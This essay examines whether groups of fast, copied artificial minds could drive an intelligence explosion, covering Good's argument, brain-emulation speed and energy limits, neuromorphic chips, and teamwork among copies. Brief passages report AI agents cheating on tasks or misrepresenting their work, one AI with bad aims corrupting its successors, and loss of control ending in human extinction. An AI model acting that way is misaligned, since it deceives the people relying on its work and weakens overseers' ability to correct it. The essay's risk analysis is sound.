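# Recursive self-improvement by groups of fast artificial minds: whether it could work and how fast intelligence would grow

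## The argument and the minds it is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial minds improve artificial minds at a growing rate, until they are far more capable than humans. It would be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense the process has already begun, though an explosion may not follow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

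The idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would not need to invent anything more. Ord points out that Good leaves one step implicit. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at designing than the one before.

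Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had described how this might happen. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they build one with that of a baby, and for a little more money, a baby Newton. They train it much as parents train a child, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons, and expected the machines to be so closely linked that whether they counted as one or several would be a matter of definition. Good guessed, wrongly, that all this would happen in 1978. The 1965 paper made a more cautious prediction, also wrong, that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

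The version of the argument at issue here makes Good's remarks about speed and numbers into premises of their own:

1. People can build artificial minds that work roughly as brains do.
2. Such minds can run much faster than brains.
3. Their owners can copy them and organise the copies into teams.
4. Such teams can design better minds.
5. The gains do not shrink too quickly from round to round.
6. Nothing outside thought holds the process to a human pace.

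(The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a different formal statement, in terms of levels of intelligence, in *The Singularity* (2010).)

A team that designs one better mind has completed one round of self-improvement. That doesn't guarantee that the process will continue, or that it will be fast if it does. It might continue slowly for a century because each round has to wait for a new chip factory, or it might move quickly for six months and then stall for lack of ideas.

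In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel name one absolute prerequisite for an explosion, a machine that understands its own design well enough to improve it. This puts the starting point quite high, because with a machine just clever enough to run a household, progress would still depend on how fast human researchers think. They add that a machine that could not untangle its own software could develop faster hardware instead. That answers one objection, but faster hardware comes out of laboratories and factories, so the argument then relies more on the claim that nothing outside thought sets the pace.

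### Emulations, brain-like AI and today's systems

Writers on this subject have had different kinds of machines in mind. One is a brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulation of a good chip designer would be good at designing chips from its first day, and its makers would need to know how to copy a brain but not necessarily why it works.

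Brain-like AI learns and thinks by methods similar to the brain's without copying any particular person's brain. Good described this kind of AI. His 1962 machine has partly random networks and learns by demonstration, reward and punishment, and his abstract for the 1965 paper predicts "vast artificial neural circuitry" in the first ultraintelligent machine. He declined to guess about later machines, which other machines would design. Loosemore and Goertzel likewise mean something that replicates the high-level functions of the brain. Such a machine would start without a human's memories, and someone would have to educate it.

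Existing systems are large programs called artificial neural networks. Training adjusts their internal settings, first using enormous amounts of human writing and other data, and then through practice on tasks with checkable answers. Besides answering questions, these systems can work as agents that write code, run it, read the result and decide what to try next.

Today's networks are software, like emulations and brain-like AI, so they have most of the digital advantages the argument needs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists these advantages. A digital mind can move to a better computer, and more computing power can speed up its thinking. Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can stop a copy and restart it later. Copies of the same network can also pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that training makes to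 each one, which human colleagues cannot do.

AI systems resemble people less in how they learn and in what they can do. A person keeps learning from each day's work and often needs only a few examples. Ord writes that even an AI system that did routine professional computer work with perfect reliability might still lack continual learning, learning from little data, and creativity. AI systems also tend to improve in batches, since a large training run can take three months or more. Their abilities are also uneven. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Chan and colleagues note that agents sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

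So the existing systems are good evidence about copying and teamwork among digital minds, and poorer evidence about what a mind that learned the way a brain does would achieve. But a trained network need not resemble a brain to be good at AI research. If today's kind of network can do that work well enough, recursive self-improvement can start without a brain-like mind.

### Speed, number and quality

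A mind's speed is how many times faster than a human it thinks. At a speed-up of 1,000, a year of thought takes about nine hours. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine a machine scientist working at that rate and going from school physics to the invention of relativity in a day, which would give it about two years and nine months of thinking. The machine in this example has only ideas that Einstein could reach, but it has them sooner.

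Number means how many such minds work at once. Human experts are slow to produce because each one has to learn everything from birth. If one artificial mind became a world expert, its owners could copy it to create a whole community of experts. A thousand copies could check a thousand computer programs for faults in the time one copy takes to check one. They would help much less with a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

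Quality of thought is the range of things a mind can work out, however long it takes. A mouse does not understand prime numbers, and neither a million mice nor one mouse thinking a million times faster would prove that there are infinitely many primes. A mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice might settle questions that no number of human researchers could ever settle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes the same three routes, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, lists as speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

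People disagree about whether the first two deserve the name intelligence. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster has not become more intelligent. Loosemore and Goertzel count both as intelligence, because even a human level of creativity would achieve more if it ran a thousand times faster. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also raises the question of whether enough speed or enough copies can substitute for quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in a common way of modelling research, enough weak researchers do as well as a strong one. In Tadepalli's own model, more capable AI can do more kinds of research task, more efficient AI supplies more labour from the same chips, and whichever of capability and efficiency improves more slowly sets the pace. On that view, a vast population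 of fast but mediocre researchers would not be enough.

### Growth that compounds, and growth that accelerates

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. Something that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a month reaches 110, then 121, then about 133. The amount added each month gets larger, but the time the quantity takes to double, called the doubling time, stays at a little over seven months.

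Growth accelerates, in the sense that matters here, when the percentage itself goes up. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Continued for six months and set beside steady growth, it looks like this:

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% a month | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% and so on | 100 | 110 | 132 | 172 | 240 | 360 | 577 |

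In the bottom row the first doubling takes about three and a half months and the second takes less than two.

A stronger kind of growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, each half as long as the last. However many doublings there are, they all fit into four years. The bottom row of the table is not like this. Its doublings get shorter too, but not quickly enough, and at every future date the quantity would still be finite. So a rising growth rate does not by itself show that a process is heading for infinity. Ord complains that some of the recent modelling runs the two together. (The equations belong with the mathematics of growth.)

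### What counts as an explosion

Good never quantified the intelligence explosion. A note to the 1962 essay explains "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science, and the 1965 paper says only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Loosemore and Goertzel think Good mainly meant the start of the process, a quick rise from the human level to something significantly above it. They themselves define the explosion as a rise to roughly 100 or 1,000 times the human level, and would call even a rise that took a century "an explosion of sorts".

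Economists' growth models use a much stricter notion, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and treats it as a sign of where the model must stop fitting the world. Genewein and colleagues expect that in a finite system frictions would lower growth rates long before then, producing an S-curve. The models can still be useful for the period before growth slows, which might cover an enormous range of capability.

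Recent policy writing instead defines an intelligence explosion by how much it speeds up progress. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean that AI produces, in months or less, advances that would otherwise take years. The same events can count as an explosion under one definition but not another. A climb to 1,000 times the human level over a hundred years would meet Loosemore and Goertzel's definition but not Chan and colleagues'. If AI made five years of progress in six months and then stopped somewhat above the human level, only Chan and colleagues' definition would be met.

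"Intelligence explosion" still means that minds that improve minds raise capability at a growing rate, to far above the human level. Yudkowsky's *New report* similarly restates Good's thesis as a process that continues long enough to vastly exceed human intelligence. An explosion requires more than a few successful rounds of improvement, but it doesn't require infinite capability. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that even if systems have become better at improving systems over a limited number of generations, sustained acceleration need not follow.

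### Why speed bears on catastrophic risk

Good's sentence about the last invention applies only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him, though Gizmodo includes it. Finding out whether a machine is that docile takes time, and so does fixing it if it isn't. Loosemore and Goertzel compare a first human-level machine that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. The underlying process might be almost the same in both cases, but governments and companies would have far longer to adapt to the slower machine.

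This matters even if growth doesn't accelerate. Ord observes that if AI only sped up the ordinary course of progress tenfold, each year would bring a decade's worth. If developers then took six months to notice a flaw in a system, five years of progress would have gone by, and flawed systems may have helped design everything built in the meantime. Ord worries about a deliberate form of this, in which one AI with bad aims corrupts all its successors. Society also has less chance to learn along the way, because when each release is a larger jump than the last, there is no period of living with moderately dangerous systems before very dangerous ones arrive.

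Defences could speed up too. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might accelerate safety research, and that in computer security attack and defence could both move at machine speed and keep pace with each other. They are less hopeful where defence depends on physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. They also expect oversight to weaken as humans do less of the research and lose the skill to spot problems in it. In the most extreme case they consider, loss of control ends in human extinction.

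Faster progress also widens the gap between competitors. If a developer is three months behind the leader and both start moving ten times faster, the same three-month delay amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old rate. The gap grows further if only the leader speeds up. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could use this to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw it coming might strike first. Good had a similar worry in 1962 and wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations. How large a lead could become depends on how quickly methods leak or spread to others, and on whether the new capabilities favour attack or defence.

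## How fast a brain-like mind could run

The claim that artificial minds could run much faster than brains starts from how slow neurons are. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, lasting about a thousandth of a second, down a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. Even a very active neuron fires only a few hundred times a second, and most fire far less often. The pulse travels at about 100 metres a second in the fastest fibres and about one metre a second in the thinnest. Transistors in an ordinary processor switch billions of times a second, and signals in copper wire or optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light. Electronics is about a million times faster at both switching and carrying signals, the figure Good expected in 1962.

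Loosemore and Goertzel consider a thousandfold speed-up a conservative estimate for a mind that keeps the brain's basic design but sends its signals through silicon and copper. Evolution had to build brains from fluid-filled tubes with slow molecular gates in their walls, so the brain's pace is weak evidence of how fast other materials could run the same design. They find it implausible that some other limit, such as the speed of light, would hold an electronic version to nearly the same pace, because two unrelated limits would then have to take effect at almost the same point.

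Thinking also seems to need few steps in a row. A person can recognise a familiar face in about half a second. If a neuron takes five thousandths of a second to respond to its inputs, there is time for only about a hundred consecutive steps, although a vast number of neurons take part in each. An electronic circuit can go through a hundred steps in less than a millionth of a second.

| Speed-up | Clock time for one subjective year | How long one clock minute seems |
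|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 1 week |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 1.9 years |

This argument compares one neuron with one transistor, but a transistor can't do a neuron's job, and nobody has a machine with a separate fast circuit for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In existing computers, each chip simulates millions of neurons in turn, which uses up most or all of the speed advantage. How fast a mind could run therefore depends on how much computing each neuron needs.

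### How much computing an emulation needs

Estimates usually go back to a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the roadmap's range for a human brain as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second (FLOPS). One high-end AI chip can manage about the low end. The high end would take more than 500 billion copies of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that runs at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The range is so wide because researchers did not know, and still do not know, which biological details an emulation has to include.

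Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how much computation a simulation needs at two levels of detail. The simpler level uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, each represented by a single number, its voltage, which rises with incoming pulses, leaks away over time, and resets after reaching a threshold and triggering a pulse. Simulating one of these neurons for a millisecond takes between 4 and 40 operations. The more detailed level uses equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which describe the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. These equations can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond, and this level also divides each neuron into five compartments.

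Synapses often take more computation to simulate than neurons, because a human brain has roughly 100 trillion of them. Simulations commonly advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so even one operation per synapse per step comes to 10¹⁸ operations a second. A program can reduce this by updating a synapse only when a pulse arrives. If neurons fire seven times a second on average, one operation per synapse per pulse comes to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, over a thousand times fewer. But in a large, densely connected network with a lot of firing, keeping track of all the pulses can cancel much of this reduction.

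On these estimates, emulating a human brain at the more detailed level and at human speed would need a cluster comparable to xAI's Colossus, which then had about 100,000 AI chips. By the same method, running it a thousand times faster would need a thousand times the computing power. Neither version includes the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so the emulated person could not learn anything new, which would severely limit their ability to do research. Brain-like AI might need far less computing power, since it has to reproduce what neurons accomplish together but not how each one works, though nobody can say how much less until someone builds it.

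Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one current AI chip can supply, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds. The simulation would therefore have to be spread over several chips that send signals to each other. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange it with each other has grown 1.4-fold, so faster processors spend more of their time waiting for data.

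Loosemore and Goertzel accept that bandwidth inside a mind could matter. If every item in working memory must connect to every other, ten times as many items require about a hundred times as many connections. They expect this to limit how deeply a mind can think before it limits how fast, because neurons exchange signals only about once a millisecond, which leaves a lot of room for faster signals.

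### Distance and heat

Light takes 0.33 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cross a machine 100 metres wide. To a mind running a million times faster than a human, that delay would seem like a third of a second. Signals take something like 15 milliseconds to cross a human brain. Light travels 4,500 kilometres in that time, so for the delay to seem no longer than it is in a brain, the machine's width can be at most 4,500 kilometres divided by the speed-up. That limit is 4.5 kilometres at 1,000 times human speed, which is larger than most data centres, and 4.5 metres at a million times.

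Signals cross real networks more slowly than light because switches and network cards add delays. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 1.07 microseconds for one hop across the network of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. If a pulse takes five milliseconds to get from one neuron to another in a brain, a machine running 1,000 times faster has five microseconds to deliver it, enough for four hops. At a speed-up of a million, it has five nanoseconds, and a single hop takes about 200 times that. The shortest connections in a brain leave much less time, so even at a speed-up of 1,000, the neurons they join would have to be on the same chip or neighbouring ones.

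Making a machine more compact shortens the distances its signals travel but makes it harder to cool. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. With the same energy per operation, a machine would need 20 kilowatts to think a thousand times as fast, about as much as ten electric heaters. At a million times it would need 20 megawatts, enough for a sizeable data centre, all released as heat in a space a few metres across. If its components used a thousand times as much energy per operation as neurons do, the millionfold speed-up would need 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large power stations. Distance and heat together therefore make a millionfold speed-up very hard for anything as large and densely connected as a brain, but neither comes close to ruling out a thousandfold one.

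### The argument that brains are already efficient

Energy limits lead some engineers to doubt that machines can improve on the brain by the enormous factors assumed in stories of sudden intelligence explosions. If the brain's synapses handle 10¹⁴ signals a second on 10 watts, with the other half of its power going to everything else, each signal uses 10⁻¹³ joules. Landauer's limit, the physical minimum for the heat a computer gives off when it erases one bit of information, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A machine a million times more efficient than the brain would have 10⁻¹⁹ joules for each signal, only about thirty times that minimum. In practice, that is too little energy to reliably look up the synapse's strength, multiply, and store a result several bits long.

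The same argument applies to design as well as hardware. Evolution arrived at similar kinds of neural circuit in several separate lineages, and AI researchers have rediscovered many of the same solutions. If a far better design existed, we might expect evolution or AI researchers to have found it. A machine also can't get around this by doing one thing at a time very quickly, because a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them unless they work in parallel, as neurons do.

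One reply is that energy efficiency and speed are different things. Animals have to find their own food, so natural selection favored saving energy even where this made brains slow. A company with a power station doesn't face that pressure. It can use as much energy per thought as a brain does, or much more, and still run a thousand times as many thoughts per hour. The brain's efficiency therefore doesn't rule out such speeds, though energy use does affect how many such minds there could be. A million minds, each as efficient as a brain and running at 1,000 times human speed, would use 20 gigawatts.

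Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A "reversible" computer, which avoids erasure, could in principle use less energy than the limit. Nobody has built one that could run a mind, and the known proposals for low-energy designs have other drawbacks, such as great size or a need for rare materials.

Brains of similar efficiency can also differ greatly in what they can achieve. Chimpanzee brains are presumably about as efficient as human ones, and an outstanding physicist's brain uses about as much power as anyone else's. Believers in the efficiency argument answer that humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly through language and accumulated culture, a step that can happen only once. That may be right about apes, but it doesn't explain why an outstanding physicist can achieve so much more than other people. On balance, the efficiency argument is a good reason not to expect a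 human-level mind to run soon on a millionth of the power, but it is weak evidence about how fast a mind could run if its owners were willing to pay.

### How close brain simulations have come

The largest simulations now match the human brain in number of neurons, but the neurons are simple and the wiring is only roughly human. In 2026 Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computers. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly each small region connects with the others, then filled in individual connections at random, so the wiring doesn't match any particular person's. To save memory, the program regenerates many of these connections from a formula each time it needs them. That works only because the synapses never change, which also means the simulated brain can't learn.

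Feng and colleagues report how well their program uses extra machines, but not how its speed compares with real time. An earlier simulation, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), gives that comparison. It used 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) to simulate 86 billion neurons, about six million per GPU, and 47.8 trillion synapses. With neurons firing seven times a second on average, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate. Running this simple model a thousand times faster than real time would therefore require a 65,000-fold speed-up.

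Simulating more biological detail takes still more computing power. Feng and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of its brain, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had only 9 million neurons, with realistic shapes and membranes, but it used 145,728 computers.

Emulating a brain also requires knowing how it is wired. Researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a tiny worm (about 300 neurons) and in the brain of the adult fruit fly (about 140,000). A single GPU can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the fly's wiring on experimental Intel chips. Models based on this wiring correctly predict how some of the fly's circuits respond during feeding and grooming. In mice, the largest detailed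 map covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the brain's some 70 million neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Besides the wiring, researchers need to know how strongly each synapse acts and how each cell responds, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while being able to tell each neuron apart. Even the worm would require almost ten times as many recordings as exist, according to an analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues.

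Some projects aim to model the brain's behaviour from data without copying its wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though the plan's feasibility and usefulness are in doubt. Such a model might help with brain-like AI. For emulating a particular person, the missing measurements are a much larger obstacle than slow computers.

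### Chips that already outrun neurons

Small simulated networks can run much faster than brains. In 2021, Kurth, Senk and colleagues ran a full-size model of a small patch of cortex faster than real time on one conventional computer (*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*). The model has about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and researchers use it as a standard test. Kurth and colleagues wanted the speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days in a living brain. Specialised digital hardware has since run the same model at about 20 times biological speed.

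BrainScaleS-1, a machine at Heidelberg University, goes much further by giving each neuron its own circuit. The circuit physically reproduces the neuron's voltage rather than calculating it. The voltage rises, leaks and resets as it does in a neuron, but typically 10,000 times faster, and all the circuits work at once. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the cortex model for 53 minutes, which covered more than a year of the network's activity. The network's firing remained stable and broadly matched that of a conventional simulation.

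This directly demonstrates the kind of speed-up that Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind, on technology from 1999, but with severe restrictions. Schmidt and colleagues had to cut the model to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses to fit it onto the machine. They also left out learning, although the hardware supports it. The speed-up lasted only while the network ran undisturbed. Changing its inputs and connection strengths and then running it for ten seconds of model time took about ten seconds of real time, so short experiments were no faster than real time. A fast mind that constantly had to exchange data with slower equipment would lose time in the same way.

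Scaling the machine up to the size of a brain would take a lot of hardware and power. Each silicon wafer has about 43 million synapses, so matching a brain's 100 trillion would take about 2.3 million wafers. Schmidt and colleagues allow two kilowatts for each wafer system as a worst case, which would total about 4.7 gigawatts, not counting the power needed to connect the wafers. A machine as energy-efficient as a brain would need only 200 kilowatts to run at the same speed. The wafers use old technology, so newer manufacturing would narrow the gap.

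The successor, BrainScaleS-2, is slower but more flexible. According to *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024), each chip has 512 neuron circuits that run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons, and small processors that can alter the connections while the network runs. This makes fast learning possible on a very small scale. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes how to link several of these chips.

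The results from small and large networks are consistent, because different things limit their speed. Schmidt and colleagues explain that a small simulation can run only as fast as its longest chain of dependent calculations allows, while a large one has to wait for pulses to travel between neurons. Nobody has yet run a simulation the size of a human brain as fast as a real brain.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

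Today's language models already produce text faster than people, without imitating neurons one by one. A model that writes 75 words a second, an ordinary rate for a commercial system, is about 30 times as fast as someone talking and over 500 times as fast as an author who finishes 500 words an hour. Neither ratio exactly measures how fast the model thinks. The speed-up is still substantial, but a model may write thousands of words of working before it answers a question that an expert would answer at once, and an agent often has to wait for a program to run.

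In principle, computers that can run a thousand minds at human speed could instead run one mind at a thousand times human speed, or ten at a hundred times. Each arrangement would produce a thousand years of thinking per year. If a problem takes ten years at human speed and each step depends on the one before, the single fast mind finishes in under four days, while the thousand slow ones still need ten years. If the problem splits into a thousand separate parts, the fast mind can work through them in turn as quickly as the slow minds can work on them all at once. So if speed and numbers really could be exchanged one for one, speed would be at least as good as numbers, apart from whatever a group gains from differences among its members.

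The number of minds usually can't be traded for speed one for one. A fast computer can easily run many slow minds by dividing its time among them, but slow computers can't always be combined to run one fast mind. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, quadrupling the number of machines from 2,304 to 9,216 kept efficiency at 93%. Doubling the number again lowered efficiency to 71%, because the machines could no longer overlap their communication with useful work. In total, eight times the hardware gave less than six times the speed.

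Memory access is another reason to run many copies of a language model rather than one fast copy. Before writing each word, or piece of a word, a chip has to fetch the network's settings from memory. One fetch can serve many copies at once, so a hundred copies running side by side cost much less than a hundred times as much as one. To make a single copy write faster, the operator needs quicker memory or has to split the network across more chips, which must then keep exchanging results. The case for speed would be stronger with emulations of different people, because each person would need a separate set of synapses. A thousand slow minds would therefore take a thousand times the memory of one fast one.

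### Whether faster thinking is greater intelligence

The computer scientist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of minds living in a virtual world inside a computer. If the computer becomes faster, the minds and their world speed up together, so the minds notice no change unless they can observe the outside world, which seems to slow down. They are no cleverer than before and have no more time to think between events in their own world.

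If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each thing they observe, which should lead to better decisions, but they receive less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information by thinking about it. If only the surroundings speed up, more information arrives and the minds have less time to consider it.

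The benefit of extra thinking time depends on the problem and on the mind. A chess program that searches further ahead usually finds a better move, but a tic-tac-toe player who already knows the perfect strategy gains nothing by thinking a million times faster. Hutter finds it hard to separate speed from intelligence, since a suitable method can turn more computing into better decisions.

The owners could instead use the extra computing power to add minds. Hutter argues that no individual would then become more intelligent, because each would still have the same limited computing power. The society might produce more inventions per year and might even count as a more intelligent being, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. He doesn't think this follows automatically from adding minds.

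People watching from outside would at first see the fast minds doing familiar things very quickly. They could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would fail to keep up, and Hutter thinks they might be unable to tell the society's activity from random noise. One reason is that efficient minds would compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks random to anyone who can't decode it. The fast minds could still talk to the people outside by slowing their messages down. Neither side may ever observe an intelligence explosion, since life would feel normal to the fast minds and the people outside would lose track of what was happening.

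Good's argument requires only that designers produce better designs in less clock time, which is more modest than Hutter's unlimited explosion. Fast minds of human intelligence could do that wherever thinking is the slow part of the work. At 1,000 times human speed, though, a week-long laboratory experiment would seem to them to take 19 years, and a human supervisor's eight-hour check of a design would seem to take eleven months.

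## What many copies working together add

The owners of an artificial mind can run it faster or run more copies of it. A company that needs ten more human chip designers has to find ten people who have each spent about twenty years in education. If the designer is software, the company can copy a file, and each copy can start work, fully trained, as soon as a computer is free. Loosemore and Goertzel consider this kind of copying central to an intelligence explosion.

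The supply of computers limits how many copies can work at once. If the first such mind needed a world-class supercomputer, Loosemore and Goertzel think a massive effort could produce perhaps hundreds of those machines, but not a million in a couple of years, so the explosion would begin slowly. Recent trends suggest that a shortage would not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that higher spending on chips, better chips and more efficient software together increase the useful computing power available to AI about tenfold each year. If that continued for ten years, ten billion copies of a system could run for every one that can run today. This assumes that spending keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, which it may not.

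Teams of copies can also be temporary. A manager could start 500 copies for an afternoon's work, store what they learned and stop them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could put one copy through many simulated lifetimes of practice in a specialty, then make as many duplicates as they need. Copies can learn from complete recordings of each other's work, though they may learn less this way than by making the decisions themselves.

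### Groups that act like one mind

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to his book, lists networks and organisations among the routes to it. Bostrom calls a group of many smaller minds a collective superintelligence if together they perform vastly better, across many general domains, than any existing mind or organisation. No member has to be cleverer than a person. Such a group would do best on problems it could split into parts and check separately.

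Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a similarly demanding way. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level minds, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

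People are at their best for only part of the day. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that if emulations didn't object to deletion, an employer could save one at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

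He expects more from experiments on teaching. A developer could teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next generation. The developer could also alter the software in ways that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would impair the emulation, but a few might improve it, and the developer would keep only those. Testing many copies could therefore produce better minds even if nobody understood why a particular change worked.

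Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its managers could test one saved version's loyalties exhaustively, then replace each working copy with a fresh copy of that version before its values drifted. This requires emulations that accept deletion. Shulman expects such groups to outcompete emulations that care mainly about their own survival. The groups could also staff an army or a police force with billions of like-minded officers, who might enforce a treaty on dangerous technology or keep a tyranny in power permanently.

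The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would achieve so much. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge back into one mind. A group that always goes back to a single saved version would therefore lose much of its ability to innovate. Hanson thinks ordinary contracts could deliver most of Shulman's gains, since an emulation could agree before copying that each copy will stop when it can no longer pay for its computer. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to work together.

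In a more recent *Science* article, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that all intelligence is social. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system as a whole worked. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to resemble the growth of a city, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem, and combine the results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same.

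The main AI evidence from Evans and colleagues concerns single models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working as a debate between several points of view, and that encouraging the debate makes the answers more accurate. Models develop this behavior when training rewards them only for correct answers. These results are a good reason to value disagreement, but they don't show that separate agents are necessary, because one model supplied every side of the debate. Copies also start out knowing the same things, unlike the people of a city.

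### Why progress grows more slowly than the number of copies

If a laboratory doubles its staff, some of the new researchers will try ideas that someone else is already trying. Everyone will also spend more time finding out what the others are doing. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses one fault in five, ten reviewers who err independently will all miss the same fault only about once in ten million times. Ten copies that overlook exactly the same things will still miss one fault in five. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because different instructions and some randomness in their output make them behave differently. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much near-identical models can gain from teamwork. They think today's groups gain mostly from working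 in parallel, with little real specialisation.

Economists often sum up the losses from duplicated work in one exponent, λ (lambda). If N equally good researchers work at the same time, they make N^λ times as much progress per year as one would. Nothing is lost when λ = 1, but when λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers make only about 1.4 times the progress.

| Copies working at once | Progress if λ = 0.5 | Progress if λ = 0.7 |
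|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 15,800 times |

These values of λ are only illustrations. Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI system, and Tadepalli notes that data on past research can't separate it from other quantities. Copies might waste less effort than people if they shared one record of what they had tried, but more if they all had the same first idea.

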